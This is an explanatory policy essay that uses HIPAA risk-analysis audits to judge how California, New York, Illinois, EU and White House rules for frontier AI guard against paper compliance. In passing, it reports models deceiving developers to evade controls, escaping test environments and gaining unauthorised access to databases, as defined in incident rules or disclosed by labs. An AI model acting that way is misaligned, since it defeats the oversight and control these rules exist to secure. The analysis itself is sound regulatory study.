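# Telling real risk assessment from paperwork in AI safety law: what HIPAA enforcement shows

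## Risk assessment duties and how they can be met on paper

A risk assessment duty legally requires an organisation to identify the harms its activities could cause, to judge how likely and how serious each one is, and usually to act on what it finds. American food processors, chemical plants and hospitals have had such duties for twenty years or more, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now impose similar ones on the companies that train the most capable AI models.

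The hospitals' duty to assess risk comes from the Security Rule, which protects patients' electronic records and was issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule is a useful precedent for AI mainly because it has a long enforcement record. The regulator has audited and graded organisations' assessments, and has penalised organisations whose assessments were missing or superficial. Much of that record concerns paper compliance, in which an organisation produces the documents the law requires but otherwise changes nothing. For example, a clinic can have a signed and dated risk assessment that nobody consulted before making a decision. The same could happen at an AI company, with more at stake, depending partly on how legislators write the duty and how regulators check it.

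### Why regulators leave the assessment to the firm

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule intervenes while the firm acts, for example by requiring it to install a certain filter or follow certain steps. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a ceiling on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, while the firm is planning. They define it as requiring firms to "engage in their own planning and internal rule-making efforts" in pursuit of specific public goals, without specifying the technology or the output. A duty to assess the danger a company poses to other people is a rule of this kind.

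The other two approaches depend on conditions that food safety doesn't meet. A technology rule works well where firms are similar and their methods change slowly, because one requirement then fits them all. A performance rule needs a result that the regulator can measure at reasonable cost. American meat inspectors long relied on sight and smell, known in the trade as "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable meat has to ship. Plants also differ a great deal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) observed that even among juice makers, no two processors share the same ingredients, techniques and facilities. So regulators turned to a system in which each processor maps its own production line, identifies the hazards at every step, sets limits at the points where it can control them, and writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds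 a limit. The people who run the line know how it tends to fail much better than an inspector who visits once a year.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) make a similar case for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that fixed rules depend on a fairly stable class of products whose problems the regulator understands, whereas AI models vary in design, training data and use, and change quickly. In one of their examples, a developer could obey a ban on racial variables and still release a model that discriminates, because the model can learn from zip codes, which correlate with race. They allow exceptions, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can face the same test as any other brake. But nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses in advance, so for these models they want the law to require flexible but continuous human oversight by the developer.

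### The two HIPAA duties

The Security Rule follows the management-based pattern. Its central duties appear next to each other in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*.

HIPAA's risk analysis requirement, at 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(A), obliges an organisation to make an "accurate and thorough" assessment of what could go wrong with the electronic protected health information (ePHI) it holds, and of the weaknesses that could let it happen. The assessment must cover risks to the data's confidentiality (nobody sees it without authority), integrity (nobody alters or destroys it without authority) and availability (authorised people can reach it when they need it).

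The risk management provision, 45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(B), requires the organisation to adopt security measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level".

Both duties bind covered entities: health plans, health care providers that HIPAA covers, and the clearinghouses that process health data between them. Most had to comply by 20 April 2005, and small health plans had another year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2010) still applied the duties only to covered entities. An amendment of January 2013 extended them to business associates, the contractors that handle ePHI for a covered entity. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the federal health department, enforces the rule.

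Neither duty specifies a method. HHS, the health department, says in its guidance on risk analysis that no single technique guarantees compliance and that the right approach varies with an organisation's size, complexity and capabilities. It leaves the format to the organisation but lists elements that every analysis must contain. The organisation must cover all the ePHI it creates, receives, maintains or transmits, wherever it is held. It must document the threats and weaknesses it can reasonably anticipate, and check whether its existing safeguards are working as intended. It must then estimate the likelihood and impact of each combination of threat and weakness, assign each a level of risk, and draw up corrective actions.

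The risk analysis should inform other security decisions, and HHS includes encryption among them. The Security Rule treats encryption of stored data as an "addressable" measure. An organisation must adopt it where that is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise must write down why not and use an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists. A poor analysis can therefore do harm by supplying the written reason for leaving a laptop unencrypted.

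A law can easily require risk analysis without requiring risk management. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but not to follow their plans. The theory is that a company required to look for savings will find some and act on them. Coglianese and Lazer think this can work when acting on the completed study serves both the firm and the public. They think the most common situation is probably one in which the firm expects to gain neither from a proper study nor from acting on it. The government then has to require both, as HIPAA does.

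### Documents that drift away from the work

Sociologists were writing about the gap between an organisation's paperwork and its practice well before HIPAA. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations have formal policies, departments and procedures because society expects them to. Having these brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation for them. But general rules often fit badly with particular tasks. Organisations cope by decoupling, Meyer and Rowan's term for keeping the formal structure in place for outsiders to see while staff do the work as they think best.

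Signs of decoupling include vague goals and managers who measure activity instead of results. A hospital, for example, reports on the patients it treats but avoids data on whether they were cured. Inspections continue as a formality, because a close look would put the mismatch between formal rules and actual practice on record. None of this requires anyone to lie. In Meyer and Rowan's account, people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith and overlook anomalies, and the arrangement can be stable for years.

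Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, examines the same problem in the courts. Virtually all American companies have adopted antidiscrimination policies since the Civil Rights Act, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, above all in senior jobs. Underrepresentation has several possible causes, so it can't by itself prove that the policies are ineffective. Edelman argues that the law is broad and ambiguous, which leaves managers to decide what it means from day to day, and that they often settle on largely symbolic policies. Lawyers and judges then adopt the managers' interpretation, and courts infer fair treatment from the presence of a policy or training programme without asking whether it works. Her argument about judges applies most directly to risk assessment, because an official who accepts the existence of a document as evidence of the conduct it describes in effect lowers the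 legal standard to producing documents.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules. It argues that all three are prominent in financial regulation. Governments choose management-based regulation in much the same circumstances, when they can't write a precise rule and can't readily measure the result. That choice therefore carries some risk of paper compliance, which better drafting can reduce but probably can't remove. The problem is likely to be worse for AI than for medical records, because data breaches happen often enough to expose a bad assessment, while the catastrophes that AI laws address are supposed never to happen.

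People who work on AI safety have begun to raise the same worry. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Developers also write safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the effectiveness of these frameworks is uncertain.

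### Why an organisation produces only paper

Organisations can file equally empty risk assessments for different reasons. One may have misunderstood the duty, another may understand it but lack the means to fulfil it, and a third may have chosen not to comply. A regulator who treats them all alike will waste effort on some and be too lenient with others.

Misunderstanding is the easiest problem to fix. An office manager who thinks "risk analysis" means having a security policy needs a clear explanation and a worked example. A fine might get the manager's attention, but without the explanation the manager will probably write a longer security policy instead of a risk analysis.

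An organisation that is unable to assess its risks needs help, or a duty that fits its size. A two-doctor practice may have nobody who knows where its data is stored or whether its backups work. HHS offers small and medium-sized practices a free assessment tool, developed by OCR and the federal health technology office, which gives them a structure to follow, but someone at the practice still has to know the answers. For AI developers, the problem can be harder to fix. They employ plenty of experts, but for some of the risks, nobody has a settled way to estimate the probability.

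Choice is the hardest of the causes, and Coglianese and Lazer show with simple arithmetic why a sensible firm might make it. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a planning exercise will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it, and expects nothing otherwise. The exercise is worth $100,000 on average, so a firm that can do it for less will go ahead without any law. Now suppose that a regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, and that there is a further 10% chance of finding a repair that would cost the firm $2 million and benefit only the public. The average value becomes

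0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

before the cost of the exercise itself. The firm now does better not to look.

Higher fines alone don't stop firms from writing token risk plans; someone also has to be able to tell those plans from real ones. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm faces one penalty, P₁, if it makes no plan, and another, P₂, if it makes a plan and fails to carry it out. Planning costs Cₚ, and carrying out the plan brings the firm a payoff M, which may be negative. A firm that has already planned will follow through when M is greater than −P₂, that is, when obeying costs it less than the penalty would. A token plan costs much less than Cₚ to write, and it avoids P₁ as long as the regulator can't tell it from a real one. Since it commits the firm to nothing expensive, P₂ hardly matters. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as a "paper exercise"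 to escape costly measures. They add that the hazards only an insider would notice are often the ones an insider can most safely leave out.

### Telling a substantive assessment from a paper one

A workable test for a substantive assessment is whether it is specific to the organisation, complete in scope, open to being shown wrong, and tied to decisions. The HIPAA duties already imply most of this. HHS expects an organisation to consider the threats specific to its own environment, cover all of its ePHI and finish with corrective actions. The assessment must also be "accurate", so it has to make claims that facts could contradict.

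Imagine a clinic whose nurses make home visits with laptops. Here is one way it might record the risk of theft:

> Loss or theft of portable devices. Likelihood: low. Impact: high. Risk level: medium. Controls: the clinic has a device security policy and trains staff every year. Status: ongoing.

And here is another:

> A laptop used for home visits could be stolen. Eleven nurses carry laptops that each hold up to 600 patient records. The IT lead's check on 3 March found that seven of the eleven have no disk encryption. Thieves have taken two laptops from nurses' cars in the past three years, and at that rate there is about an even chance of another theft within a year. The risk level is high. The IT lead will encrypt the seven laptops by 31 March, and until then their users will leave them at the clinic overnight. The IT lead will repeat the check on 1 April and withdraw any laptop that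 still fails.

The shorter entry gives a threat, ratings for its likelihood and impact, and the average of the two as the level of risk, a shortcut that HHS's guidance permits. But any clinic in the country could file it unchanged. "Low" would still be a defensible rating if a laptop disappeared next month, and deleting the entry would change nobody's work. An inspector could check the longer entry's claims in an afternoon by counting the laptops and looking at their settings. Two thefts are a thin basis for a forecast, but the reader can see that basis and argue with it. The entry also gives a named role a task to finish by a set date, so it will be clear on 1 April whether the clinic has done it.

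Detail alone isn't enough. A consultant could invent the eleven nurses as easily as the word "medium", and a regulator who only reads documents might be more impressed by the invention than by an honest but clumsy assessment. Detail makes the clinic's claims easier to disprove, but this helps only if somebody compares the entry with the laptops.

A single entry also cannot show that an assessment is complete. To check that, someone has to compare all the entries with a list of the places where the clinic keeps patient data. If the clinic also stores its backups on a drive in an unlocked cupboard and no entry mentions the drive, the assessment fails on scope, even if the page about laptops is good.

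## What frontier AI rules require developers to assess and show

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish an account of how it handles catastrophic risk, and then to do what it promised. HIPAA, by contrast, requires a clinic to assess its risks accurately and thoroughly, and the clinic can't lower that standard by writing a weaker policy. European Union law is closer to HIPAA than the state laws are. The White House accord of September 2026 covers some of the same ground but consists only of promises.

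California's is the only one of the state laws in force as of December 2026. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a long amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The state's official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that some duties, including a yearly outside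 audit, start only on 1 January 2028. The duty to have a framework also starts on that date.

### What California requires

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as sharing one template, and their definitions are nearly identical. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have a few duties, such as reporting incidents, but only large ones must write a framework.

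The acts define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
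- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Many small harms that add up to a large one therefore fall outside the definition.

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the enacted California text, whose central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies as a result, its use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Another is how the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

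Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include these in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model.

A model that stays inside the company doesn't require a release report, but the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's records law.

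Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An incident can also count without such harm if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's server during a test and hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer in this way.

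A large developer that breaks these rules or fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk only indirectly. They must describe how they assess their models, do what they have described, and summarise the results. A framework that left out assessment would be incomplete, but a developer that described a superficial assessment and carried it out would probably comply.

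SB 53's closest equivalent to HIPAA's "accurate and thorough" standard is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It should cover a company that runs a test and hides a bad result, but it is harder to apply to a company that never runs the test and doesn't claim to have done so.

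### New York's regulator and Illinois's auditor

New York's law was originally tougher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the March amendment replaced the state's computing-power test for a large developer with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, still differs from California's law in some ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten subjects. A court could use those words to reject a vague framework, though none has had the chance yet. A developer must also report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

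The largest difference is that New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, at the developers' expense. Developers need this office's agreement to change the three-monthly schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, which lets it make regulations only about which federal incident-reporting rules count as equivalent to the state's.

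New York also requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement has to contain mainly the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and does not have to mention risk.

Illinois also requires an outside audit. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this a significant step beyond the other two states. Legislators elsewhere had tried and failed to include a similar requirement. CSIS, a Washington think tank, traces these attempts in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of nine frontier AI rules and proposals. The first version of the RAISE Act required third-party evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The law firm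 DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", that would require large developers to hire auditors licensed by the federal government.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. The auditor also explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.

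The audit under the Illinois act checks whether a developer kept its own commitments. An auditor could find that the developer had skipped a test listed in its framework, or had released a model that no senior person reviewed. But the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the developer set its thresholds low enough or estimated a risk correctly. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

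### Europe's duty to assess

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the direct order that the state laws lack. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The act, as adopted, gave the European Commission the power to fine providers from 2 August 2026.

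CSIS finds that European law also covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The European rules include dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A provider can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. Like the states, the Code requires a framework, which the signatory sends unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, normally by the time of release, the signatory also sends a report explaining why it considers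 the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report resembles the longer of the two laptop entries in the previous section, because a reader can check whether the stated conditions have occurred.

Signatories also commit to proceed with a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The Code lets them write their own criteria for "acceptable", but they must defend those criteria to an official who can read the full argument. The Commission can also demand further documents or test the model.

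The AI Act doesn't require third-party evaluation, but signatories to the Code agree to have independent evaluators test their models. The Code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when signatories search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find. An external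 auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company deals with the issues.

The companies also promise to ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord covers behaviour that a developer might not have to report under SB 53.

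The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene the board committee.

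The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due. That may be sensible if the auditors help shape the standards, but each company will still set the standard for its own audit, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

A signatory that falsely announced a clean audit could still be liable in California, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

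### The rules compared with HIPAA

The table covers New York's and Illinois's duties as they will stand once they start.

| Rule | Assess, or describe a method? | Standard of quality | Separate duty to reduce risk | Who outside the organisation sees the full assessment | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Assess | "Accurate and thorough" | Yes, to a "reasonable and appropriate level" | OCR, when it asks | No routine check; OCR can audit |
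| California SB 53 | Describe a method and follow it | None, beyond a ban on misleading statements | No; the developer applies the mitigations in its framework | Nobody as a matter of course; the public and the state get summaries | Optional; the developer must disclose how far it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe a method "in detail" and follow it | As in California | As in California | As in California, but the new office can consider further reporting duties | Optional, as in California |
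| Illinois SB 315 | Describe a method and follow it | As in California | As in California | The auditor; the state gets summaries and a redacted audit report | Yes, yearly, on compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess | Evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art | Yes | The AI Office, for companies that sign the Code | Not under the act; under the Code, yes, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Monitor capabilities and alignment | Each company's own minimum standards | A promise to fix identified issues | The auditor, as far as its work requires | Yes, but with no date for finishing |

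The state laws differ from HIPAA most in letting developers decide how strict their assessments must be. Suppose two developers' frameworks both cover biological weapons. One promises to hold back any model that helps biology students complete more than 30% of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks until an outside team has tried and failed to break its safeguards. The other promises to "consider appropriate safeguards where testing indicates elevated risk". Each then releases a model that helps students complete 35% of the tasks, without an outside test of its safeguards.

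The developer with the 30% threshold has broken its framework and faces a penalty. The other developer has probably complied, provided that it considered some safeguards and summarised its results honestly, even though its model poses the same danger to the public. HIPAA's two duties would hold both companies to the same standard, and the second developer could not use its vaguer promise as a defence.

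Publication does put some pressure on the vaguer company, because researchers, journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks. If the stricter developer later drops its 30% threshold, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days. All three states also require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, so a good published standard could gradually make the frameworks more demanding. But all of this relies on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, and a company that was vague from the start has no dropped threshold to justify.

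### The case for "trust but verify"

California's legislature left this discretion in SB 53 on purpose. It wrote in the bill's findings that the aim is to create more transparency, and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning as an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a policy that doesn't work, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. Models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

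One proposal is to let AI companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the technical expertise, and have them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, a weak framework has some value as evidence. If five developers publish clear thresholds and a sixth publishes only generalities, a legislature learns what it can reasonably demand of the sixth.

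SB 53 offers some support for the worry about fixed rules. Its one fixed technical number is the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, and its drafters expected that number to go out of date. They directed the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. A list of compulsory tests would probably become outdated sooner.

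The "verify" half is much weaker. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary or to test a model. California's best check may be the developer's own staff. The act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. These employees would know whether anyone had read an assessment before the release decision, but they would have to be willing to report their employer. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

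Singer and colleagues think SB 53 needs more work. They want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider it an open question how detailed a framework should be. Two of them have since moved, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services, so the group knows the arrangement well but isn't fully independent of it.

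Their argument justifies letting the company choose its method, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out a standard of quality. HIPAA also leaves the method open, but it requires the assessment to be "accurate and thorough", a standard the regulator can enforce when an organisation chooses a poor method.

A defender of SB 53 could reply that a regulator can recognise a thorough account of where a clinic keeps its records, whereas experts still disagree about what a thorough assessment of loss of control would contain. A standard that nobody knows how to apply might only produce longer documents. This objection is serious for the most speculative risks but weaker for basic failures, such as testing a model only with its safeguards switched on or leaving out a version that staff already use every day. New York's new office may be the first state body able to act on this distinction, since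 it could use its rulemaking power to specify what describing a method "in detail" requires.

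## How HIPAA auditors graded risk analyses

OCR has twice checked samples of health organisations to see whether they had done the "accurate and thorough" risk analysis that HIPAA requires, and most had not. In 2012 its auditors visited 115 organisations. In 2016 and 2017 they reviewed documents from 207 organisations and graded them on a five-point scale.

Congress ordered periodic audits in the HITECH Act of 2009, and OCR chose which organisations to audit without waiting for a breach or a complaint. The results are therefore more representative of ordinary practice than OCR's investigations, which usually start after something has gone wrong.

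### The 2012 visits

The accounting firm KPMG carried out the 2012 audits for OCR. Its staff read documents in advance, then spent three to five business days at each organisation, interviewing managers and sampling records. *HIPAA Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Audits* (Rinker, 2013) presented OCR's first analysis of the results. KPMG examined security at 101 of the organisations, and about two-thirds had no complete and accurate risk assessment: 47 of 59 health care providers, 20 of 35 health plans and 2 of 7 clearinghouses. OCR's director at the time, Leon Rodriguez, described many of the analyses as shallow. Organisations often had not updated them after adopting new business strategies or information systems, according to Health Data Management's *What HHS/OCR Will Look for in HIPAA Compliance Audits*.

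KPMG also recorded a cause for every failure. In 163 of the 593 security findings (27%), the organisation didn't know the requirement existed, and risk analysis was one of the requirements they most often didn't know about. By then, the Security Rule had applied to most of them for about seven years. Other causes included a lack of resources and "complete disregard", so the auditors found all three reasons for empty paperwork described earlier: misunderstanding, inability and choice.

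The visits also turned up conduct that a document review could easily miss. Some organisations produced "newly minted" policies that they had never trained anyone on. KPMG found intentional misrepresentation, and some organisations disavowed what their own staff had told the auditors. Rinker gives no numbers for these cases.

### How the desk audits worked

In 2016 and 2017, the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) used desk audits, which review submitted documents without a visit or a technical test. It did so partly to find out whether desk audits were useful and cheap enough to continue. OCR's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes the design and the results.

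OCR first sorted covered entities into categories such as hospitals, pharmacies, individual practitioners and health plans, taking account of size, location and ownership. It then drew organisations at random from each category and replaced any that it was already investigating. Replacing them may have made the results look slightly better than the industry as a whole. The final sample contained 166 covered entities, 150 of them health care providers. OCR randomly assigned 63 of the 166 to an audit of risk analysis and risk management, and the other 103 to one of privacy and breach notification. Each covered entity also had to list its business associates. OCR drew 41 business associates at random from the combined lists and audited all of them on security.

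An organisation had ten business days to upload its documents. For risk analysis, OCR asked for the current analysis and earlier ones, the policy for conducting them, and evidence that the people responsible had access to the documents and reviewed them periodically. For risk management, it asked for evidence of security measures that the organisation had adopted "as a result of the current risk analysis", as quoted in AGG's *New OCR Guidance for Phase II HIPAA Audits* (2016). To satisfy that request, the organisation had to connect each measure to a risk it had found.

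OCR also discouraged organisations from sending too much. McGraw (2016), in *HIPAA Privacy, Security & Breach Notification Compliance Audits*, told them to leave out superfluous material and limited each file to 10 megabytes. Under the audit protocol, which HHS updated in July 2018, auditors will not search through compendiums of policies for the relevant page. They check the risk analysis against a list of elements and compare it with the previous one to see whether the organisation has updated it.

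After reading the documents, OCR sent each organisation draft findings, allowed ten days for a reply, and issued a final report with the grades. It treated the audits mainly as a way to help the industry improve, and promised not to publish a list of audited organisations. It could still open a separate compliance review if an audit revealed a serious threat to patients' data. The 2012 visits had led to no penalties or settlements, according to TeachPrivacy, so an organisation had less to fear from an audit than from an investigation. That may have encouraged organisations to answer honestly, but also to spend little time on their answers.

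### The grades

The table gives OCR's scale and the number of organisations that received each grade.

| Grade | Meaning | Risk analysis: covered entities | Risk analysis: business associates | Risk management: covered entities | Risk management: business associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies with the goals and objectives of the requirement | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Substantially meets the criteria, with appropriate policies and adequate evidence of putting them into practice | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
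| 3 | Addresses the requirement minimally; the organisation has tried, but its implementation is inadequate or it has misunderstood something | 20 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | Negligible effort, such as policies copied directly from an association's template, or generic and poorly documented evidence of training | 21 | 12 | 28 | 21 |
| 5 | No evidence of a serious attempt to comply | 13 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | | 63 | 41 | 63 | 41 |

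Only 16 of the 104 organisations earned a 1 or a 2 for risk analysis, and 52 earned a 4 or a 5. Chance can't explain so poor a result, because if the 63 covered entities were a simple random sample, the share of all covered entities deserving a 1 or a 2 would probably be between 8% and 25%.

The grades for risk management were worse, with only 9 organisations earning a 1 or a 2. An organisation that hasn't identified its risks can't show that its security measures respond to them, and OCR gave this as a reason for many of the low grades. OCR also found organisations that had identified their risks and then failed to act on them.

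Grade 4 comes closest to paper compliance, because an organisation with a 4 could have had a complete set of policies in its own name. A regulator who asked only whether a document existed would probably have passed some of these organisations, whereas even a careless one would have noticed that an organisation with a 5 had nothing serious to show. Thirty-three organisations received a 4 for risk analysis and 49 for risk management, in both cases well above the number that received a 5.

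The privacy audits show how much results depend on what auditors check. HIPAA requires covered entities to give patients a notice of their privacy rights and to post it prominently on any website about their services. Of the 103 covered entities in that part of the audit, 59 earned a 1 for posting the notice, but only 2 earned a 1 for its contents, even though OCR offers a model notice they could have used. California's requirement that AI developers publish a safety framework invites the mistake of checking only that the framework is online, because anyone can confirm that in a minute.

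### Confusion and improvement

In HHS's *OCR Issues Audit Report on Health Care Industry Compliance* (2020), Roger Severino, then OCR's director, promised to continue enforcement until health care organisations "get serious about identifying security risks". His wording suggests that they weren't trying, but judging by their own replies, many seem to have been confused.

Fifty-six organisations, including covered entities and business associates, responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis. Twenty-eight agreed with OCR's recommendations or adopted them. Another 20 said they had misread the law or the request for documents, and had sent too little or nothing.

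OCR didn't report how many had misread the law and how many had misread the request. A clinic that misread the law probably had no proper risk analysis, while one that misread the request might have had a good analysis and failed to send it. The requests do seem to have been confusing. Medical Economics' *OCR adopts do it yourself desk audit* describes security and compliance officers who struggled to understand them and had nobody to contact with questions after OCR's webinar. But an organisation that received a bad grade has a reason to blame the request.

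Confusion about the request can't account for most of the low grades. Even if all 20 organisations really had a risk analysis that deserved a 1 or a 2, the number of good analyses would rise from 16 to 36 out of 104, and about two-thirds of the organisations would still have fallen short. That is close to the result of the 2012 visits, when auditors could ask somebody for the missing document, though the match may be partly luck because the two rounds used different samples and methods.

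A single grade also doesn't show whether an organisation is improving. One small provider sent OCR an inadequate risk analysis from 2010, a much improved one from 2013, and a comprehensive and detailed one from 2015. This is only one case, but it shows that a small organisation can learn to analyse its risks well. OCR could see the improvement only because it had asked for earlier versions. A regulator could ask an AI developer for its assessments of its last three models. If the developer is learning, the later ones should include tests and risks that the earlier ones missed.

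### Signs of a paper risk analysis

OCR described the failures in enough detail for other regulators to use them as warning signs. If a state office asked an AI developer for the full risk assessment for its newest model, the documents would probably look more impressive than a clinic's, but they could fail in the same ways.

The most basic failure was sending irrelevant documents. When OCR asked for a risk analysis, it received a description of a patient's prescription insurance coverage, a document about pharmacy fraud, and a conflict-of-interest and code-of-conduct form for employees to sign. An AI developer might similarly send its ethical principles, its rules for users, or the model's scores on a coding benchmark. These might be accurate and useful for other purposes, but the office would still not know how this particular model might help someone build a weapon, or what the developer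 had done to find out.

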